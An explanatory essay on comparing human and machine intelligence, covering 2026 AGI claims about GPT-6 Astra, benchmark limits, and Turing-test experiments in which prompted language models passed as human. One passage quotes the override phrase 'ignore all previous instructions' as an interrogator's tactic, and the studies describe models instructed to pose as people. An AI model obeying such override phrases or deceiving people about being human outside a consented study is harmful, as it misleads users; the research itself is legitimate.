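# Comparing human and machine intelligence: what tests of artificial general intelligence can and cannot measure

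## What is being compared when human and machine intelligence are compared?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive abilities, whereas a chess program matches or beats them at only one. Authors define the exact threshold differently, and the field has no agreed way to tell when a system has reached it. Such comparisons go back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge must tell a machine from a person through a text conversation. The machines compared with people today are mostly large language models ("models" for short), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and act. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that a model develops its own problem-solving methods during training, without engineers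 writing them by hand, and that its developers cannot readily tell what those methods are.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI had used to train Astra, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*.

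In March, Huang used a definition borrowed from the podcaster Lex Fridman, who had asked when an AI system would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said that the time was now. He added that Fridman had not required the company to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 such AI agents building Nvidia at zero, according to Jacobs (2026) in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. Shortly before that post, Huang had dismissed the term AGI as effectively meaningless, according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", Information Age reports.

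Money has nevertheless depended on the term AGI. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept the right to use OpenAI's technology first in its products until OpenAI declared AGI, and a panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how such a panel would decide.

A week after the Astra launch, the AGI Society, an association of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on AGI, tried to do roughly what such a panel would have to do. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from the fact that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore gathered the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared Astra's known results with them. The tests range from Turing's conversation game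 to a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Marcus and Brundage would count success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and the evidence on Astra was incomplete. For Turing's game it could cite only results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed dimensions of intelligence.

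Most of the evidence came from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI systems. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which consists of business workflows with many steps. These scores alone cannot show that the model is superb at mathematics or poor at office work, because each benchmark has its own difficulty. A score of 41.4% could be well above or well below what an experienced office worker would manage. To compare the model with people, someone has to give the same tasks to a stated group of people and measure their performance, which is called the human baseline.

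A test score also differs from the ability the test is designed to measure. Psychologists call that ability, such as working memory or reasoning, a construct. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, a score can mislead if the tasks fail to isolate the ability or if the model's training data included the test items.

A test result also depends on the software around the model, called the harness, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers from one step to the next and which tools it may use. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, tools included, but concede that this is a little like calling a person more intelligent for having a calculator. The AGI Society adds a case in which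 credit could easily go to the wrong system. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased, more capable model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then formalised and checked it. If so, only that later work is evidence of Astra's abilities, whatever the proof shows about machine intelligence in general.

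### Level, similarity and mechanism

Two pupils who each get 80 questions right out of 100 perform at the same level. Their behaviour is also similar if they got the same 20 questions wrong in the same way, but not if each missed a different 20. Even two pupils with identical answer sheets may have reached their answers by different methods.

Arguments about AGI regularly confuse three questions about a machine: whether it does as well as people (level), whether it answers as people do, mistakes included (behavioural similarity), and whether it works the same way inside (mechanism). A shared mechanism should produce similar answers, and similar answers produce similar scores. But equal scores are only weak evidence of similar behaviour, and even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism.

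Some four decades ago, cognitive scientists settled on terms for comparing systems by their outputs and by their processes. Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, recount that Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also follow the same step-by-step procedure, built from the same basic operations. David Marr made a related distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it. Richardson and colleagues point out that Turing's game can establish weak equivalence at most. They also think Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is too strict a standard for comparing a brain with a computer, and they propose an intermediate grade, in which the two systems match on features of the working process such as trial and revision or the handling of uncertainty.

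A machine can give the same answer as a person, and the same explanation, but reach the answer by a different process. Anthropic traced part of what happens inside one of its Claude models when it adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The model answers 95, as a competent adult would. When asked how it got there, it gives the method taught in school, which is to add the units, carry the 1 and add the tens. But Anthropic found two paths running in parallel inside the model, one producing a rough estimate of the total and the other working out the last digit exactly, and the answer came from combining the two. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic by itself.

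The example is a good one, but Anthropic compared the model with the schoolbook method, not with people doing sums in their heads, and many people would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. Its tracing technique also captures only a fraction of the model's computation. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained simple classifiers that could recover the carries of an addition from the internal activity of a small open model, Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then altered that activity in ways that should have made the model continue as though a carry had changed. In 64 test pairs, one method produced the predicted answer 12.5% of the time in the fully trained model and 1.6% of the time at an earlier stage of training. Another method never produced it. Researchers can evidently read information from a model's internal activity without being able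 to show that the model uses it. Of the three kinds of claim, those about mechanism currently have the weakest evidence.

People and machines can also perform at the same level while behaving differently. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), people and AI agents did tasks such as mental rotation and sequence prediction. A classifier based on how each participant did the tasks could tell people from machines even where their performance was equal. Its average score was 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

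Once these questions are separated, some of the claims in the September dispute are compatible. Brockman and Huang made claims about level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, titled a post about the same model "An Alien Mind" and wrote that AI can only simulate facets of human behaviour, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports. A system could perform at human level and still work in an alien way, so both could be right. But the questions are related. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, complained that so little is known about how Astra works that he felt less confident about what it can and cannot do. His point about evidence is fair, because a score covers only the tasks in the test, and knowing the mechanism is one of the few grounds for predicting how a system will do on other tasks.

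### Whose intelligence, and how much of it

Burnell and colleagues trace the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, though Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* dates it to the mid-20th century. In 2001 Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, suggested it to Ben Goertzel as the title of a book, which Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. Companies later adopted the term. OpenAI defined it in its charter, and Brockman gave a looser definition in a 2026 interview quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026). Researchers often cite a 2025 definition by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

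| Definition | Standard of comparison | Abilities required |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain, in complexity and speed | Essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence |
| Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007 | None stated | Varied complex problems, including ones unknown when the system was built; some self-understanding and self-control |
| OpenAI's charter | "Humans", whom the system must outperform | Most economically valuable work |
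| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult | That adult's cognitive versatility and proficiency |
| Fridman, March 2026 | The founder of a billion-dollar company | Starting, growing and running one |
| Brockman, earlier in 2026 | Human-level performance | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer |

The 2007 wording doesn't mention people, and neither does the formal definition of intelligence that Legg and Marcus Hutter published that year, which is based on an agent's ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. Definitions that do mention people compare machines with different groups of people. Nearly every human who has ever lived would fail Fridman's test, while a system might conceivably pass it with a lucky product and still be unable to do much of what a well-educated adult can. OpenAI's charter leaves open whether "humans" means the typical worker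 in a trade or the best one.

The range of abilities expected of AGI has also changed. According to Science News, an early ideal was a machine that could do anything a person can, including making coffee and fixing a car, but most of the field adopted narrower definitions when robotics lagged behind computing. Brockman's version covers only tasks done on a computer, and he expected the result to remain "jagged", very strong at some things and weak at others. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that redefinitions based on benchmarks or economic work have dropped the core of the original idea, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

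They have a point, but the standard also gets raised. Scientific American cites Douglas Hofstadter's observation that people redraw the border of "real intelligence" whenever a machine crosses it. Roytburg presents the Marcus–Brundage list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

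Comparison is difficult partly because generality and level of ability are separate dimensions, as Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Because those early models were general, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI to their arrival. Goertzel, after using Astra, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another veteran of the field, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. Agüera y Arcas is judging machines by the range of their abilities, Goertzel by the quality of those abilities, and Bach by how the machines acquired them.

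### Two systems with the same average

A yes-or-no verdict can hide much of what a cognitive profile shows. A cognitive profile is a set of separate scores for different abilities. A hypothetical profile might cover four abilities and give, for each, the percentage of adults in a reference group whom the system outperforms.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical reasoning | 95 | 15 |
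| Factual knowledge | 90 | 20 |
| Learning a new skill from a few examples | 15 | 95 |
| Reading a social situation | 20 | 90 |
| Average | 55 | 55 |

Both systems qualify as AGI if the term means an average above 50, but neither does if it means beating the typical adult at every ability. A third system that scored 55 on each ability would meet the second definition. No rule that treats the four abilities alike can separate A from B, because their columns contain the same four numbers in a different order. This applies to the average, the lowest score, the highest score and the number of scores above some line. But the difference between A and B would matter to someone choosing a system to help with mathematics or with a new and unpredictable job.

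The two systems get different scores once someone decides that some abilities matter more than others. If mathematics and knowledge count for 40% each and the remaining two abilities for 10% each, System A scores 77.5 and System B 32.5. Reversing the weights swaps the scores. OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" amounts to such a choice of weights, with the weight of each human ability based on wages and prices.

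## What does the Turing test measure, and have machines passed it?

In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague to be worth discussing, with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and has to decide which is which. The machine tries to pass for the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator. According to *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, the players can talk about anything for as long as the interrogator wants, and many interrogators take a turn. Turing argued that if the interrogators could not reliably tell the witnesses apart, they would have no grounds for calling the person intelligent and the machine not.

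Turing first described a game with no machine, in which the witnesses are a man and a woman, the man pretends to be the woman, and an interrogator has to pick out the real one. He then asked whether interrogators would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. Taken literally, that makes the man's success rate the standard: if men fooled the interrogator in 30% of games, a machine would only have to do the same. But Turing's paper does not describe the game consistently. Jones and Bergen (2026) point out in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* that in some passages a man and a machine both pose as women. Both witnesses would then be lying, which would probably make the interrogator's task harder. In the version that most researchers treat as standard, the machine claims to be a person, and the human witness only has to convince the interrogator of the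 truth.

### The forecast for 2000

Turing also predicted how well computers would play the imitation game by about the year 2000, and people often mistake this forecast for the pass mark. He expected that after five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification. Elaph's *معركة خاسرة" للبشرية.. كيف أصبح التمييز بين الإنسان والروبوت شبه مستحيل؟* (2026) restates this as computers passing for people at least 30% of the time. An interrogator who is right 70% of the time can still usually tell people from machines, so a machine could fulfil the forecast and fail the test.

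In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human, beating the organisers' threshold. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in English, so judges could attribute its mistakes to his age and his grasp of the language. Elaph reports that the philosopher Markus Pantsar objected that this was unfair. The threshold was also very low. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, came close to it in one of Jones and Bergen's experiments, convincing interrogators it was human in 27% of games.

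The businessman Hugh Loebner paid for an annual Turing test contest for several decades. It stopped after 2019 because he had died and the money had run out, according to Biever's *The easy intelligence tests that AI chatbots fail* (2023). The first language models with a serious chance of winning came later, so academic researchers tested them instead.

### What counts as passing

In a simplified, two-party version of the test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is a person or a machine. The results are hard to interpret because a high score may reflect a general tendency to call witnesses human. If interrogators call 80% of witnesses human whoever they are talking to, machines and people both score 80%. In an earlier two-party study that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and GPT-4o 77%.

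The three-party version is harder for the machine. The interrogator has to name one of the two witnesses as the human, so a general tendency to answer "human" gives the machine no advantage. The interrogator can also compare the machine with a real person, not just an imagined one. When other researchers tested older language models this way, interrogators correctly identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

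A machine passes the three-party test if interrogators do no better than chance, meaning they are right in about half the games. But interrogators who pay no attention would do just as well. Similarly, in a small experiment, interrogators who were right in seven games out of ten might only be guessing, because someone tossing a coin would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. A result at chance is therefore meaningful only if the same interrogators, under the same conditions, can identify a machine that is easy to spot, such as ELIZA. If they identify ELIZA but not a language model, inattention can't explain the result.

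### The experiments of Jones and Bergen

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported the first three-party tests in which machines met this standard. PNAS published the full study, with one more experiment, in May 2026. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from their university and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight games, four as interrogator and four as witness. The interrogator saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with a person on one side and an AI system on the other. After at most five minutes, the interrogator named the human, stated a degree of confidence and gave a reason. The machines' replies were delayed according to message length. The two groups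 played 1,023 games, and a typical conversation had eight messages.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. Each was tested with two prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The basic prompt stated that the model was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the rules, some recent news and details that the human players would know, such as the current list of psychology courses. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, and GPT-4o with only the basic prompt, served as comparisons.

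The win rate in the table is the percentage of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human, so random guessing would give 50%.

| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
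| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

Both groups identified ELIZA as a machine significantly more often than chance, so the interrogators were paying attention and had enough information to judge. Both groups chose GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human more often than they chose the human witnesses. Prolific participants did the same for LLaMa-3.1 with that prompt, while the undergraduates showed no significant preference between it and the human witnesses.

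To check whether the short time limit had helped the machines pass, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment, in which 205 Prolific participants played 396 games of exactly 15 minutes. A typical conversation had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1 both passed. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, which was only marginally above chance after a statistical correction, and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, which was not significantly above chance. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, since LLaMa-3.1 had won 65% of the shorter games on Prolific, and ELIZA's win rate fell from 27% to 17%. But either fall could be due to chance, and the participants were different people.

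Machines have passed the standard Turing test, at least in short conversations with interrogators who have no special training. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* also treats the test as passed in its original conception, and counts the result as one piece of evidence among many about chatbots' intelligence. Jones and Bergen suggest harder versions, with conversations of an hour or more, interrogators who are experts in AI or psychology, rewards for correct answers, and practice with feedback.

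GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is an odd result for a test of whether two things are indistinguishable, because reversing the interrogators' verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time. Interrogators evidently noticed some difference between the witnesses and misread it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine can fit the idea of a person better than a real person does. They don't regard this as a failure, because people also vary in how human they seem, and one person might regularly beat another as a witness. They also suggest that the human witnesses, who had no coaching, might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

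### What the persona prompt adds

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%. The model had the same knowledge and reasoning ability in both conditions, so the win rate can't be a direct measure of either. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it can write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can't. The Turing test measures behavioural similarity rather than level of ability, and specifically the similarity that an interrogator can perceive in a conversation.

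Jones and Bergen think a pass still counts if the model needs to be told what sort of person to be. Every AI system needs some programming or instruction, and a language model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave this way without a prompt. These are good reasons for saying that the machine passed, but they don't settle how much credit belongs to the people who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen chose the prompt after an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models, so they had already done part of the work of finding out what seems human. Bergen concedes something like this in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to figure out what that would take.

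In a May 2026 experiment in Finland, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) had the model write its own persona. They told ChatGPT 5.2 in a few sentences that they were organising a Turing test and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who writes short and sometimes incomplete sentences, forgets details and uses light sarcasm. It also listed habits that usually give chatbots away and should be avoided, such as bullet points, balanced arguments and constant friendly validation. Segersven and Henttonen used this prompt throughout, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer, and the model passed. A 2026 model could apparently identify what it takes to seem human, provided that someone asked it to as a separate step.

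### What interrogators asked, and what gave machines away

Turing imagined interrogators asking about arithmetic, chess and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19% they asked whether the witness was human. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Interrogators were most often right when they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried a "jailbreak", a phrase like "ignore all previous instructions" meant to make a model drop its prompt. Few interrogators did either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may have been better at the game anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Models can draw on a great deal of training text about being in love or feeling the wind on one's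 face.

Interrogators most often based their verdicts on the witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many wrote that they could just tell. Their verdicts were most accurate when they mentioned how a witness handled questions, for instance by always asking one back, or when they noticed that a witness didn't know something, which was a good sign that the witness was human. A machine that shows everything it knows is therefore likely to lose, which is a strange property for a test of intelligence. Bergen told UC San Diego that GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off their knowledge.

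Even ELIZA's wins depended partly on what people now expect of machines. Some interrogators picked it as the human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They were presumably used to polite chatbots, and the same program might well have had a different win rate before those existed.

Jones and Bergen argue that superficial tricks alone cannot explain a pass, since the machine is compared with a real person and has to seem more human than half of the people it meets. But if interrogators decide mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat people who write differently, even if it is no better than them at anything else. This happened in the Finnish experiment.

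### The test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail and registered that prediction before collecting data. Models see much less Finnish than English in training. Written standard Finnish also differs a good deal from the colloquial language. Many Finns use AI and might recognise how it writes. In earlier imitation games between groups of people, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

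Thirty-six people completed the experiment. Each acted as judge and as human witness at the same time, with different partners. Judges sent each question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together, and said which was human. After at least three questions, they gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen classed the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain.

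That result is at chance, but the study was small and did not include ELIZA. With 36 verdicts, the margin of error includes a true accuracy of about 68%, close to the figure in Turing's forecast. The 178 judgements made after individual questions are more informative. They were also at chance overall, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, but the results varied by strategy. Segersven and Henttonen scored each strategy by subtracting wrong judgements from right ones and dividing by the total, so 1 means always right, 0 means chance and −1 means always wrong.

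| What the judge relied on | Judgements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or feelings | 73 | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge of a physical situation | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The groups are small, and the two researchers often disagreed at first about how to classify a judgement. But the negative score for language is too large to be the result of guessing. The judges had noticed a real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In 23 cases they cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and they were right twice and wrong 15 times.

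According to Segersven and Henttonen, when people imitated other people in earlier imitation games, outsiders gave themselves away most often by their lack of fluency in the local style. The model was fluent, but the judges didn't know that. Judges who looked for signs of a personal self did somewhat better but were less confident in their verdicts. In a previous test with rock climbers, a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the outcome depends on the model, its prompt, what the human players have in common, and how well they understand current AI.

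Shared background may also explain why Jones and Bergen's undergraduates were better interrogators than their Prolific participants, since they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or places to have lunch. Even so, the undergraduates chose GPT-4.5 over the fellow student in 69% of games. Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently made people better at identifying the human.

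### Captions, colours and eye movements

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues studied a wider range of tasks in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2026. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI agents on six tasks, and had 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges make 72,191 decisions about them. In most of the tests, unlike in Turing's game, the judge could not ask questions, and instead saw one answer or one finished conversation and said whether it came from a human or a machine. Their 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the tests in detail.

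For each task, Zhang and colleagues average the percentage of human answers that judges labelled human and the percentage of machine answers that judges labelled machine. They call this average the imitation detectability. A score of 50% means judges can't tell human answers from machine answers, and 100% means they always can.

| Task | Human answers judged human (%) | Machine answers judged machine (%) | Average (%) |
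|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 67 | 46 | 57 |
| Giving a word associated with another word | 58 | 47 | 53 |
| Conversation | 66 | 47 | 57 |
| Naming the main colour of a picture | 55 | 61 | 58 |
| Naming three objects in a picture | 53 | 63 | 58 |
| Eye movements over a picture | 63 | 50 | 57 |

Judges correctly identified machine answers most often when the task was naming objects (63%) or colours (61%). But they also mistook nearly half of the human answers on those two tasks for a machine's, so the high rates partly reflect a greater readiness to answer "machine". Judges' average accuracy was between 53% and 58% on each of the six tasks.

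Individual systems differed more than tasks did. On object naming, a vision system called Detectron fooled judges 49% of the time, while the next best system did so 35% of the time. When BlenderBot, an older chatbot, talked to another AI, judges called the conversation human 67% of the time, compared with 64% for conversations between two people. According to *Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o do all six tasks without task-specific training, and its detectability ranged from 44% to 56%.

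Some of these tests were easy to pass. In the eye-movement task, judges watched a sequence of dots that showed where a person or a program had looked. When Zhang and colleagues laid eye movements over the wrong pictures as a check, judges were right only half the time. Judges detected grossly abnormal movements with 82% accuracy, but they could not tell whether a normal-looking path suited the picture. Passing this test therefore shows only that a machine's eye movements are not grossly abnormal.

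An answer, such as a single associated word or a choice in an economic game, can also contain too little information to show whether a person or a machine gave it. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, 647 raters saw pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by a language model. They told the two apart better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player may cooperate or betray the other. The model always cooperated in that game, while people sometimes didn't. When the raters could also read written justifications, they beat chance in every game but one.

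Zhang and colleagues ran one test close to Turing's own. In a mobile app, a judge questioned a person and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and judges identified the machine every time, even when the human witnesses tried to imitate one. Judges could recognize the model by its refusals, such as "I am unable to answer questions related to politics", and by the length and timing of its messages. But Antipov notes that there were only ten of these conversations, and ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy of about 75%. A larger follow-up, with 28 people and 188 trials, used Llama 3 70B with its safeguards switched off. Judges made some mistakes, but they became more accurate as the conversation went on. Passive judges, who only read transcripts, gained little from longer ones, which suggests that choosing the questions matters more than having a lot to read.

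### Machines as judges

The AI judges were mostly simple statistical classifiers, trained on labelled examples and working from numerical summaries of the answers. On picture descriptions, such a classifier recognised 72% of the human answers and 83% of the machine ones, although it never saw the pictures. Antipov gives 90% and 72% for naming objects, and 79% and 80% for eye movements. The classifier did worst on conversation, at 65% and 67%, but it saw only single sentences, while people read the whole exchange. The classifiers also relied on different evidence from people. BlenderBot was the hardest chatbot for people to detect and the easiest for the classifier.

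The comparison favours the classifiers, because they had far more training than the human judges, most of whom had none. When Zhang and colleagues cut the classifiers' training to the few examples that people received in a separate experiment with feedback, people did better than the classifiers on picture descriptions, about equally well on conversation, and still worse on word associations. On the visual tasks, people moved ahead on colours but not on objects or eye movements. Classifiers also did worse on AI systems absent from their training, and were slightly worse than people at judging conversations from those systems. So human and machine answers differ statistically in ways that people fail to notice, but a detector trained on one set of machines may not work on the next.

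Systems that performed better on a task were not reliably better at imitating people. The comparison is clearest for picture descriptions, because researchers already have standard scores for their quality. The system GIT scored higher than another system, BLIP, but BLIP passed for human more often. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 described a picture accurately but left out some of what made it striking to people.

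## Why might passing the Turing test fail to show intelligence?

The win rates of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 bear on machine intelligence only if passing the test is good evidence of intelligence. Most philosophers doubt that it is. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, breaks the inference they reject into two premises and a conclusion, roughly as follows:

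1. If a machine passes the Turing test, it gives sensible replies to what the interrogator says.
2. If a machine gives sensible replies to what the interrogator says, it is intelligent.
3. Therefore, if a machine passes the Turing test, it is intelligent.

In this debate, "intelligent" means able to think or reason at all. Even a rather dull person is intelligent in this sense, so even if passing the test did show intelligence, it would not show that a machine had reached AGI. Failing the test does not show that a machine lacks intelligence, either. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, accepted that a machine might think in a way very different from a person and fail for that reason.

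### Judges who get it wrong

Passing the Turing test shows that interrogators could not pick out the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine's replies were sensible. The philosopher Ned Block illustrated this difference with the program ELIZA in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). ELIZA looks for key words, ranks them and fills in a stock reply. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it asks about the father, because "father" ranks above "everybody". Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block thought that a more complex but equally mindless program might fool almost any judge, and that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how gullible people are. Judges can also reject a thinking machine because its style is machine-like. Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford added in "Turing Test Considered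 Harmful" (1995) that the outcome depends heavily on how clever and well informed the judge is, which the rules don't cover.

Better experiments deal with part of the problem. Jones and Bergen's interrogators usually identified ELIZA as the machine when they could compare it with a real person. But this result doesn't show that they could detect a better program of the same kind, which is what Block was worried about.

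GPT-4.5's 73% win rate raises a different problem, because judges chose it as the human more often than they chose the real person. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine can't score above 50% in a properly run experiment. That would be true if judges erred only at random, but even in a well-run experiment they can share a mistake, as the Finnish judges did about slang. A 73% win rate is a failure if passing means that judges can't tell the witnesses apart, but a clear pass if it means that they take the machine for a person at least as often as they do a real person. Either way, it doesn't show that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the people it beat.

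### A machine that only looks up its replies

Even if the judges are right that the replies are sensible, passing the test may not show intelligence. In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson questioned whether success at a single game could show thinking, regardless of how the player achieved it. In his parody of the test, someone puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to guess whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. A box of rocks, rigged to drop on the foot, might fool the guesser just as often, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people. The obvious reply is that conversation is a much broader test. Turing chose questions and answers because they can cover almost any field of human activity.

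Block imagined a machine that could talk about anything without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's remarks are sensible throughout. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It would always reply sensibly, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

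Block thinks a program can have intelligence of its own even though somebody had to write it. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence would belong to the machine, just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to its parents.

Even for a short chat, the table would be enormous. Block assumes there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he says is arbitrary. A typical five-minute game in Jones and Bergen's study had eight messages, about four of them from the interrogator. If each of those four could be any of the 10¹⁵ sentences, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, and the table would need a reply for each. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so storing one reply per atom would take ten billion Earths.

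This estimate is too low because interrogators may also type nonsense, which was one of the best ways to catch a machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, allows messages of up to 500 characters, made mostly of common words, and counts about 10³⁶⁷ possibilities for each turn. Over 50 exchanges, that gives about 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ (McDermott gives 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰ because of an arithmetic error).

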